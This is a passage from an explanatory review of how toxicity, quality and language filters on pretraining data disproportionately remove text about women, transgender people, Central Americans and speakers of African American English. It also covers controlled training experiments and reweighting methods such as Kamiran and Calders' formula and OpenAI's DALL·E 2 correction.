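| Quality (resembles Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality (resembles pages recommended on Reddit) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

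Every word list and toxicity classifier removed at least as large a share of the mentions of women as of men of the same origin. Some of the gaps are negligible, such as Perspective's difference of about four mentions per sample between Western women and Western men. But Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women more than four times as often as mentions of Western men.

Nobody read the removed sentences to see how many were harmless, so these rates don't measure how much of the gap comes from mistakes. The men whom the filters removed most often had much the same jobs as men in the unfiltered data, mainly actors, writers and politicians. Among the women removed most often, pornographic actors and models were unusually common. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from sexual content, which the Shutterstock list was meant to catch, although a sentence about a pornographic actor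 may come from an interview or an obituary. The most frequent matches for the Hatebase list include "slave" and "married to", which appear in many harmless histories and biographies.

The quality classifiers removed more mentions of men than of women, and they removed so much text that they changed the gender balance more than any abuse filter did. A developer who audits only the abuse filter will therefore miss the larger change. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. By the paper's figures, the Shutterstock list would lower that to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based quality classifier would raise it to 24.7%.

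These results apply only to people well known enough to be in Wikidata, where men and Westerners are overrepresented. They leave out sentences about "a Nigerian nurse" or "my trans daughter", and text about people who are not famous may be quite different.

### How little the filters agree

The three toxicity classifiers mostly removed different sentences. Perspective flagged 459, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of Perspective's sentences, but only 35.8% of those flagged by Dolma's classifier. Together, profanity-check and Dolma's classifier flagged about 3,850 sentences, but both flagged only a quarter of them.

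Different thresholds may account for some of this. Stranisci and Hardmeier required a score of at least 0.8 from Perspective and profanity-check but used the Dolma classifier's yes-or-no output. Even so, a developer can learn little about one toxicity classifier from an audit of another, and has to repeat the audit after switching.

The quality classifiers kept most of the sentences that one of the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as toxic, and both were more likely to keep a flagged sentence than an unflagged one. The Reddit-based classifier kept 69.3% of flagged sentences but 55% of all sentences, so the flagged share of the data rose by about a quarter. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences, while the published paper gives its rate for flagged sentences as 90.5% in a table and 93.5% in the text. Some of the flagged sentences were surely harmless, since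 the lists and toxicity classifiers make many mistakes, but there is no sign here that filtering for quality reduces abuse.

### Transgender people and Central Americans

For their 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues searched about 103,000 web documents for names, nationalities and words for gender identity. They ran four filters and the guardrails Llama-Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. HateBERT, the only filter not in the previous table, is a classifier based on a language model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention cisgender (not transgender) people and sentences that mention transgender people.

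| System | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often, but only one of the four filters did. The Shutterstock list and the guardrails also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

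The percentages are high because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them among 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, rather than across ordinary web text. Selecting sentences this way can create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose a list of sexual words flags 1% of all sentences about each group, while a second filter flags 1% of those about cisgender people and 0.3% of those about transgender people, with no overlap. Among the flagged sentences, the list's rate is then 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, for cisgender people and 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%, for transgender people. These figures nearly match the real ones for the Shutterstock list, even though the list in this example flags both groups at the same rate.

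The guardrails' rates could have a similar cause. If most of the sentences about transgender people were included because they contained sexual words, the guardrails classified more sexual text about that group than about the other.

The published rates don't quite fit the description of the sample either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to about 77%. The audit gives a reason to test whether the Shutterstock list removes too much text about transgender people, but it doesn't establish how much the list removes. Measuring that would require the total number of sentences mentioning each group, including those that no filter flagged.

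The two annotators' verdicts can't settle this question because the shares they would have kept, 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, aren't broken down by group. Both annotators were linguistics undergraduates on an internship, and they agreed only moderately. Some of the choices were hard, and two other people might well have reversed them. For example, an annotator objected to a sentence promoting webcam performers because it objectified sex workers, while an annotator wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers could otherwise feel unrepresented.

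The most extreme result is for sentences that mention Central Americans. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of them, Llama-Guard 95.9% and Hatebase 0.2%. A rate so close to 100% is unlikely if the sentences come from many unrelated news stories, travel pages and family histories. A few websites repeating the same sexual advertisements could produce this pattern, because a list of sexual words would catch nearly all of them and a list of racist words almost none. Stranisci and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the systems erase Central American content, but they don't report how many websites the sentences came from. Their margins of error for these rates treat each sentence as independent, although they resampled whole documents when they measured agreement between systems. Counting the websites and reading twenty of the sentences would probably show whether repeated advertisements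 explain the result.

### Whose pages the filters remove

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied who wrote web pages instead of whom the pages mention. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with an "about me" or "about us" page and paired each of these pages with another random page from the same site. They used a model trained to recognise phrases like "I am a designer" to identify people's occupations, and other software to find the places they named. They then applied six quality filters and four filters meant to keep only English text.

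The quality classifiers gave higher scores to pages on the same subjects as their reference texts. When the classifier based on pages recommended on Reddit removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 31% of the pages from home inspectors. When it kept only the highest-scoring 10%, it kept 43% of the pages from game developers. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower with all five quality classifiers, but the effect was small.

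All ten filters removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for professional editing. A set of simple rules on length, repetition and common words removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. One reason is that many organisations sell things, and their pages contain short lists of products instead of sentences.

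English filters raise the same question as abuse filters, because a page may score low either by mistake or because much of it isn't in English. One of them removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Almost 30% of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial equipment and production, a subject that scored low everywhere, so Lucy and colleagues compared regions while holding subject and length constant. Asian pages still had the lowest scores with all four English filters. The researchers then read paragraphs that the filters had marked as not English. Some were in Chinese, Spanish or Polish, while others were in English but contained many names of local people, places or products.

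The true loss may be larger, because the researchers first had to leave out pages that an English filter scored below 0.5. They also left out race and gender, because few people state them on such pages and guessing would have caused errors. The method therefore suits occupations and places better than most of the groups that an abuse filter is meant to protect. A developer could still use it to collect pages by people who describe themselves as, for example, trans or Muslim, and run an abuse filter on those pages.

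### Sixteen filters on African American Language

The dialect of a text gives some evidence about its author. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages from RedPajama-v2. They compared pages that their dialect classifier scored at 0.8 or higher for African American Language with an equal number that scored that high for mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language pages average scores that made removal more likely. Two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference text.

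This result is consistent across very different filters, but dialect may not explain it, for two reasons. First, the native speakers' check of C4 showed that most pages with such high dialect scores don't contain the dialect, and some are lists of search terms that any good quality filter should remove. Second, the African American Language pages were about a third shorter on average (510 words or word pieces against 785), and Lucy and colleagues found that most of the quality and English filters give longer pages higher scores.

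The comparison also used average scores, not removal rates. A filter that removes the lowest-scoring 10% of pages affects only the bottom of the range, and the difference between two groups' averages doesn't determine how much of each group falls there. The developer has to apply the intended threshold to find out how much text each filter would remove from each group.

A second experiment used conversation transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics, which were more certain to be in the dialect or close to it. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than both the tweets and the lyrics, and 12 scored the tweets higher than the lyrics. So the filters tend to favour everyday speech, the kind of text that is hardest to find online. Slang and swearing may affect the scores more than grammar does. The experiment had no transcripts, tweets or lyrics in mainstream English for comparison,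 so it can't show whether the dialect itself lowers the scores. A developer could test this by rewriting harmless sentences from the transcripts in mainstream English, without changing their meaning, and counting how often a filter removes one version but keeps the other.

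## Measuring what the trained model gains and loses

An audit shows which documents a filter removes, but not how the trained model will change. The model may learn the same stereotype from the documents that remain, or lose an ability that nobody expected to depend on the deleted text. To find out, the developer has to train models on different versions of the data and test them.

### Comparing three models

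The experiment needs three models of the same design. One trains on all the data and another on the filtered data. The control trains on data from which the developer has deleted the same amount at random. All three then take the same tests of prejudice, of general ability, and of ability on text by or about particular groups. These results are invented:

| Test | All data | Filtered | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
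| Stereotype score (50 means no preference) | 62 | 57 | 61 |
| Questions answered correctly | 70% | 67% | 68% |
| Questions in a minority dialect answered correctly | 60% | 52% | 57% |

Filtering lowered the score on the general questions by 3 percentage points. The control lost 2 points without any filter, so 2 of the 3 points came from having less data and 1 came from which documents the filter removed. On the dialect questions, the score fell by 8 points, 3 from having less data and 5 from which documents were removed. Without a control, a developer might have attributed the whole loss to a shortage of data and run more web pages through the same filter.

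The control has to contain the same number of words as the filtered data. C4's word list removed mostly long documents, so a control that lost the same number of documents would have kept far more text and made the filter look worse than it was. All three models should also train for the same number of steps, because otherwise the model with the most data also gets the most computation. Models trained on identical data still differ a little by chance, so it helps to train each version several times.

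Some researchers leave out one of the three models. *TBDFiltering* compares filtered text with a random sample by training Google's Gemma 3 models of various sizes on 172 billion tokens. This shows whether the filter chooses better text than chance does, but not whether keeping all the text would have been better than filtering it.

### What toxicity filters cost

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion weights each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the data. For the toxicity filters, they used Perspective to score the documents in a version of C4 made without the word list, then removed those that scored above a threshold. The table compares the resulting models with one trained on the whole corpus.

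| Documents removed | Data kept | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7% | 0% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9% | −9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6% | −24% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8% | −35% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2% | −52% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4% | +16% |

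Stricter filters made the models write less toxic text. The researchers had each model continue each prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation scored as toxic. For harmless prompts, this happened 41.8% of the time with no filter and 19.8% with the strictest one. But filtering also lowered question-answering scores, by 2.0 points when the filter kept 76% of the data and by 2.7 points when it kept 61%.

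The models also became worse at recognising toxicity, mostly on the hardest examples. On the final round of DynaHate, a collection of posts written to fool hate speech detectors, the strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On Toxigen, which contains subtler statements about minorities, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Before testing, every model received extra training on labelled examples from the same collections, but this did not make up for what the filter had removed.

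The last row of the table shows the reverse experiment, in which Longpre and colleagues removed the least toxic 8% of the data. The model trained on the remaining data was better at answering questions and recognising toxicity, but it wrote more toxic text. That trade-off might be acceptable for a moderation tool, but probably not for a children's tutor.

The researchers also tested the C4 word list, which removed 21% of the data and cut toxic output by 26%. Filtering with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 achieved almost the same cut by removing only 14%. However, the researchers also used Perspective to measure toxicity, which favours it in this comparison.

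Small differences in these results may be due to chance, because the researchers only had the resources to train each version once. They report two sets of scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4, and these differ by 1.9 points on one of the four recognition tests, although the averages over all four differ by only about 0.1. The steady decline from one threshold to the next is therefore better evidence than any single figure.

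### Why quality filtering had a different effect

A quality filter improved the models even though it removed data. Longpre and colleagues used the classifier that Google had built for two earlier language models, which gives higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 raised question-answering scores by 2.5 points, and training on only the highest-scoring 46% still raised them by 0.7 points. The models also improved at recognising toxicity, by up to 1.8%.

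The models improved most on questions about biomedical and academic subjects, although the classifier gives such text low scores. They got worse at questions about books, by 2.2 to 6.7 points, although the classifier gives books high scores. The researchers conclude that a single quality score can't predict which subjects a filter will help.

Quality filtering also raised toxic output, by 7% to 11%. One likely reason is that highly toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average and had higher quality scores than less toxic documents. Novels, for instance, are carefully edited but often contain swearing and sex. This agrees with Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality classifiers let most flagged sentences through.

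However, the size of the increase is uncertain. Removing the highest-quality text instead of the lowest also raised toxic output, by about 10%, which suggests that the unfiltered model in this comparison happened to write unusually little toxic text. The 11% increase shrinks to about 6% when measured against the paper's other scores for unfiltered C4.

### Whether the loss comes from having less data

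Longpre and colleagues warn that the toxicity filters may have hurt question answering simply by leaving less data. They trained no size-matched control, and their other results don't settle the matter. Three of their filters each removed about a quarter of C4:

- The quality filter raised question answering by 1.2 points.
- The toxicity filter lowered it by 2.0.
- The reversed quality filter, which removed the best-scoring text, lowered it by 3.1.

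Random deletion would probably have fallen somewhere between the two quality filters, and that range is wide enough to include the toxicity filter's result.

But the amount of text can't be the only factor. The researchers also trained models on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources, leaving out one kind of source at a time. Removing code and mathematics, 19% of the data, lowered question answering scores by only 0.1 points, whereas removing books, 7% of the data, lowered them by 2.7.

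*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* includes the missing control, but for a far smaller model. The researchers trained it on a corpus of about 100 million words, including speech to children, subtitles, books and Wikipedia. The model resembles BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words. Training took about 30 hours of graphics-chip time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, which made it practical to try several versions of the corpus.

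The bias tests were StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of sentences used to check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to an alternative that contradicts the stereotype. A score of 50 means the stereotypical sentence gets the higher probability half the time. The measure of general ability was the average score on three tests of grammar and basic knowledge of the world.

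Deleting the toxic sentences lowered bias more than deleting the same number of harmless ones, and both reduced ability by the same small amount. More capable models tend to score as more biased, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones. Without the harmless deletions as a control, it would be unclear whether the drop in bias was a side effect of making the model worse.

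This is the most direct evidence that toxic text itself contributes to measured bias, but it is limited. The researchers matched the number of sentences but not the number of words, and they plot the bias scores without giving exact values. They repeated another experiment with four random starting points and found little variation, but they do not report doing the same for the deletion of toxic sentences.

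### Changing sentences instead of deleting them

The same researchers tested three ways of changing the text. In one, Meta's Llama 3.3 rewrote the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning, and the researchers discarded only the 0.42% that it could not clean up. The model trained on the rewritten text was slightly more capable than the one trained on the original corpus, but its bias fell surprisingly little.

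The researchers suggest that Llama may have added its own biases to the text. Much of the bias may also have been in the meaning, which Llama had instructions to preserve.

In another experiment, the researchers added a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, with the gender swapped. This made the corpus 59% larger. The model learned some grammar more slowly at first, but it ended with close to the original model's ability and clearly less bias. As a control, the researchers enlarged the corpus by duplicating random sentences instead. That model lost as much ability as the first, but its bias fell only a little. The reduction in bias therefore came mainly from balancing the genders rather than from repeating text.

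Among the swapping methods, a program that randomly changed references to people's gender or race reduced bias the most. It altered 84.9% of the passages, nearly always by changing gender, and the model's ability improved slightly. At this scale, the program reduced measured bias without reducing the model's ability, which deletion did not achieve.

### Minority dialects and identity terms

An average score can hide losses that fall mainly on one group. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested for such losses with four models of 1.4 billion weights. They trained one on all of C4 and three on versions filtered with Perspective. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt scored as toxic, and how often each model correctly predicted the last word of a passage.

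| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic output | Last word correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 34.9% |

Most of the reduction in toxic output came from removing the first 15% of documents. Keeping 22% of the data instead of 57% reduced toxic output by only another 3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 9 points. A model with less than a third as many weights, trained on all the data, predicted 41.9% of the last words correctly, so the strictest filter lowered accuracy more than using this smaller model did.

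Score thresholds also transfer poorly between projects. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents here, while Longpre and colleagues kept only 61%, even though their threshold of 0.3 was more lenient. Their version of C4 still contained the pages that the word list removes, and Perspective may have changed between the two studies.

Welbl and colleagues compared groups by measuring each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next. Before filtering, the loss was 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English. This is roughly equivalent to choosing among 250 equally likely continuations at each step for the first set of tweets (*e*<sup>5.53</sup>) and among 120 for the second. Filtering raised the loss on both sets, but raised it more on African American English.

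Filtering also created new gaps between groups. The unfiltered model handled Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering but the largest increase afterward.

These models had no size-matched control either. Random deletion can also hurt small groups more, so some of the widening gap may come from the amount of text removed. The gap for actresses is harder to explain this way, because the unfiltered model showed no weakness there. To judge a filter, a developer needs both a size-matched control and separate results for each group, and none of the experiments described here has both.

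Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage from other methods that delete nothing from the pretraining data. They took OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 and tried training it further on non-toxic comments, steering its choice of words in two ways, and generating ten answers and keeping the least toxic.

One of the steering methods multiplied the model's perplexity (the number of equally likely continuations) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The other steering method has an adjustable strength. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on White-aligned English before steering and almost 400 times at the highest strength. The tweets in the two dialects were matched for meaning,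 so a difference in subject can't explain the gap.

People who compared the models' continuations noticed the damage too. Every detoxified model tended to go off topic when continuing a tweet in African American English. Every method except further training on harmless comments, which is the method closest to filtering, made the text less fluent overall.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity labels that all four methods used. Annotators mislabeled some dialect as toxic, and real abuse often names minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. A pretraining filter built on such labels can repeat the mistake. The paper is therefore good evidence about biased labels, but its effect sizes are weak evidence about the effects of deleting pretraining data.

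### What stereotype tests miss

A model can score well on a stereotype test for the wrong reason. A model that has learned nothing chooses between the two sentences at random and scores 50, the same as a model that has learned the stereotypes but does not favour them. A model can also score 50 overall by favouring stereotypes about one group and reversing them for another. The score is therefore useful only alongside a test of ability and separate results for each group.

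The two sets of sentences in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* produce bias scores that don't agree closely, so the researchers averaged them. The paper also cites earlier work in which such scores corresponded only loosely to bias in practical tasks. For example, a model that rates "he is a nurse" and "she is a nurse" as equally probable might still rank job applicants unfairly.

Gender swapping has another advantage on these tests because it trains the model on pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, and some test questions have the same form. Part of the improvement may come from this resemblance, so a developer should also test the model on the task people will use it for.

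Loss has a different weakness, because it can stay almost unchanged when a model stops writing about a group. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that check a model's output. If such a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least *ε*, it can't raise the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by more than

−ln(*ε*) / *n*

If the filter rejects 90% of texts about actresses and accepts everything else, the loss per token on a 100-token text about an actress rises by at most 2.3 ÷ 100, or 0.023, even though the model produces such texts only about a tenth as often. The researchers warn that filtering the training data raises similar concerns. A large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but bias can also exist when the gap is small, so the developer should also count how often the model mentions each group and read what it writes.

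### What toxicity scores miss

If the same classifier filters the data and grades the model, its mistakes can look like improvements. Suppose the classifier flags harmless sentences containing the word "gay". The filter removes them, the model learns to avoid the word, and the classifier then gives the model a better score for avoiding it. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity in their review of research that used Perspective. The same problem affects the toxicity results of Longpre and colleagues and those of Welbl and colleagues.

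Human readers confirmed that filtering made the text less toxic on average, but they disagreed with many of the remaining flags. Welbl and colleagues had people read continuations that scored above 0.75 for toxicity, and the readers judged most of those from the strongly detoxified models harmless. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering such scores further could mean removing more harmless text about gay people without making the model less abusive.

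Automatic scores also exaggerated a difference between dialects. For 72% of prompts in African American English, the unfiltered model produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 59% of prompts in White-aligned English. Human readers found almost no difference, with average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They read only 100 continuations for each dialect and model, so they could have missed a small difference.

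Scores from different years can't be compared safely either, because Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which scores from a later version changed the ranking of 37 language models, although the models had not changed. Once Perspective API closes, nobody will be able to score a new model on the old scale. A developer should therefore grade models with a stored classifier, use a different one for filtering, and have people who know the relevant dialects read a sample.

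### Whether results from small models carry over

Few developers can train three full-sized models to test one filter, so they rely on smaller ones. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* tests whether a small model can fairly substitute for BERT. It applies six bias-reduction methods to both models and finds that the resulting changes in bias and ability are strongly correlated between them (0.98). But a high correlation is easy to get with so few methods, and none of the six alters the original training data.

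The researchers found better support in the experiment that changed gender and race at random. Other researchers had already tried this on RoBERTa, a larger model, and the small model showed a similar pattern with about 800 times less computing. But even BERT and RoBERTa are tiny by current standards, and they fill in missing words instead of writing text. The researchers recommend using small models to find promising methods, which developers should then test on larger ones.

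Some effects of training data change with model size. When Longpre and colleagues tested models on text from different years than their training data, performance fell by an average of 0.41 points per year of difference for a model with 1.5 billion weights, but only 0.08 points for one with 20 million. Testing only the smaller model would have missed most of the effect.

The effect of quality filtering can reverse, as it did when Mohri and colleagues moved from their smallest models to larger ones. They also added documents with the words in random order. These documents hurt the smallest model, but a model with 330 million weights did better with most of the mixtures that included them than it did without them.

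The same may not hold for prejudice. Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary and educational text. A model that can ignore nonsense may still learn a stereotype, because a stereotype sometimes helps it predict ordinary text and nonsense doesn't. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out dangerous biological knowledge, hypothesizes that filtering works well against specific knowledge but poorly against general tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise facts.

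Post-training can also reduce toxic output, and most of the toxicity scores above come from base models, which people rarely use without it. A filter that halves toxic output in the base model may make little difference to the finished product, while the damage to the model's handling of a dialect remains. The developer should run the three-model comparison at several sizes, apply the usual post-training to each model, and test again. If the filter's benefit shrinks as the models grow but the loss for a group does not, the filter will be less useful in a larger model than the small-model results suggest.

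## Removing fewer examples and reweighting the rest

If a filter harms a group too much, the developer can delete less and change how much the remaining examples count. Reweighting gives every example a weight in training, so an error on an example with a weight of 2 changes the model twice as much as the same error on an example with a weight of 1. These weights are separate from the weights on the connections inside a neural network. A developer can reweight examples instead of deleting them, or to correct a distortion that deletion caused. Other methods still delete data, but they target the examples that most harm the model's performance on the group for which it performs worst.

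### The reweighting formula

For records with a yes-or-no outcome, a widely used formula is the one that Kamiran and Calders (2011) set out in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*:

weight = *P*(group) × *P*(outcome) ÷ *P*(group and outcome)

Here *P* is a share of all the records. The top of the fraction is the share that a combination, such as hired women, would make up if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is the share it actually makes up.

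Suppose an employer hired 30 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. Women are 50% of the applicants and the employer hired 40% of all applicants, so if hiring were unrelated to sex, hired women would be 20% of the records. They are only 10%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 2.

| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 30 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 20 |
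| Rejected men | 20 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 30 |
| Hired women | 10 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 20 |
| Rejected women | 40 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 30 |

In the weighted data, the hiring rate is 40% for both men and women. The overall rate is still 40%, and no record has been removed or relabeled.

Deletion can also equalise the rates, but it loses more data. The smallest deletion that works is to drop 25 hired men, so that 5 of the remaining 25 men are hired, matching the women's rate of 20%. This leaves 75 records and halves the overall hiring rate from 40% to 20%. To keep the overall rate at 40%, the developer would have to drop about 17 hired men and 25 rejected women, leaving 58 records.

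Reweighting has a cost as well, because a few heavily weighted records can dominate the result. The effective sample size measures this:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

In the example, this is 100² ÷ 120.8, or about 83, so an average calculated from the weighted data is roughly as precise as one from 83 equally weighted records. That is better than 75, but 83 describes the data as a whole. There are still only ten hired women, and anything specific to one of them now counts double.

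For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders propose sampling from each combination until it reaches its weighted count. In this example, that means keeping 20 of the 30 hired men and using each hired woman twice. In a variant called preferential sampling, the developer duplicates or drops the borderline cases, on the theory that discrimination affects them most.

The researchers tested their methods on 48,842 census records, from which a model had to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of simple questions, predicted a high income 16.5 percentage points more often for men than for women. Leaving sex out of the training data did not help (the gap was 16.7 points), probably because other entries, such as "husband" and "wife", reveal it. Preferential sampling cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1%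 to 84.3%. Reweighting gave a somewhat worse trade-off between the gap and accuracy, though its accuracy stayed high.

### Why equal rates are a contestable aim

The formula treats any link between group and outcome as something to remove. Kamiran and Calders prove that this has a minimum price in accuracy, measured against the recorded outcomes. If a model starts out reproducing those outcomes perfectly and has to keep the same number of positive answers, the price is

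2 × (share of group A) × (share of group B) × (gap in rates)

For the employer, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40, or 20 percentage points. The model has to reject ten men the employer hired and accept ten women the employer rejected.

Whether those 20 changes are mistakes depends on the records. If the employer turned down qualified women, the changes may correct its decisions. If the outcome is a disease that doctors diagnosed accurately, the changes are wrong diagnoses. People who agree about the facts can still disagree about the aim. Some want an employer to treat equally qualified applicants equally, even if that leaves different hiring rates. Others think differences in qualifications result from earlier unfairness, which the employer should not pass on. Sometimes the law decides, and Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that stopped insurers from charging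 women less than men, although records showed that male drivers had more accidents.

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used simulated data to measure the harm that reweighting can do when the labels are accurate. The minority made up a fifth of the simulated population, and 13.5% of them had a condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. The model missed 30.7% of the minority's cases without reweighting and 36.8% with it, which is about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the minority.

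The gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three quarters of the reduction came from worse results for the minority. The usual measures would have made this look like progress, because the gap shrank and overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. The minority's results got worse with all six types of model the researchers tried, from simple formulas to a neural network.

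Reweighting is more likely to harm small groups in this way because it pulls each group's predictions towards the overall rate, which is closest to the largest group's rate. When the group with more cases was the majority, its rate of missed cases rose by only 2 points.

Reweighting can also have the opposite effect. Ionescu and colleagues note that doctors may screen women from ethnic minorities less often for postpartum depression. The records then show too few cases among these women, and reweighting may partly correct for the undercount by raising their predicted risk. A developer therefore has to find out whether the labels undercount a group before choosing this formula, and should compare each group's error rates before and after using it.

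### How OpenAI repaired a filter's side effect

The data for text and image generators has no column for "hired" or "rejected", so the formula doesn't apply directly. But a developer can calculate weights that undo the distortion a filter caused. In 2022, OpenAI described doing this for DALL·E 2, a program that generates images from written descriptions.

OpenAI wanted to remove the violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned ones collected from the internet. It trained classifiers for both and set their thresholds to favour recall, accepting many false positives. To check the result, it trained two models using an earlier design called GLIDE, one on all the images and one on the filtered set. The filtered model produced less explicit material, but it also showed a stronger gender bias. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered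 model drew almost only men.

OpenAI suspected two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased themselves. The filters used only the images, so the company could use the captions as a separate check. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%.

The company explains its remedy with an example dataset in which half the photos show cats and half show dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cat photos and 75% of the dog photos, dog photos make up a third of what remains. Giving each remaining dog photo a weight of 2 restores the balance.

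Real images don't come in two tidy categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, using equal numbers from each. The weight of an image is

*P*(unfiltered) ÷ *P*(filtered)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. In the pet example, a classifier that could recognise only the species would give dogs a 60% chance and cats about 43%. The weights would be 1.5 and 0.75, so each dog would again count twice as much as each cat.

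OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple. A very good one would have learned the filter's own rule, so it would have identified every image that the filter removes and given all the others the same score. Since only those others remain in the training data, they would all have received the same weight, and the reweighting would have had no effect. A cruder classifier picks up broad categories, such as pictures of women, that are rarer after filtering.

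With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI also trained the filtered model further on the weighted images, and it then behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples where it had been most biased. This is good evidence that weights can undo a filter's side effects, but OpenAI did not try to fix the bias in the original data. The unfiltered model already drew too few female executives, and the weights only brought the filtered model back towards it.

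This was also an easy case, because many pictures of women were left and making up for losses of 14% and 6% takes an average weight only about 9% higher for pictures captioned "woman" than for those captioned "man". But reweighting can't restore what the model would have learned from a particular deleted image. The filters had removed roughly 5% of all the data, and OpenAI says most of those images did not break its rules.

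For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This left more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, though the system card gives no figures. The output was still not representative, because an early version of the model mostly drew people who looked white, young and female by default. When a filter removes mostly harmless material, narrowing it is a better first step than reweighting, because it keeps the harmless examples in the training data.

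### Subsampling compared with reweighting

Developers can also balance a dataset by subsampling, which means deleting examples at random from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. This sometimes works better than keeping all the data.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares the two methods on four tasks. It treats each combination of a label and an attribute as a group and measures accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

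- In CelebA, the model decides whether a celebrity has blond hair. Only 1,387 of about 163,000 training pictures show blond men.
- In Waterbirds, it tells water birds from land birds, most of which appear against their usual background.
- In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" are a tempting but unreliable clue.
- In CivilComments, it decides whether an online comment is toxic. Comments that mention groups such as Muslims or Black people are labelled toxic about twice as often as others.

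The reweighting here makes every group count equally, which is a different target from Kamiran and Calders' formula. The table also includes group DRO, which during training keeps raising the weight of whichever groups the model is doing worst on.

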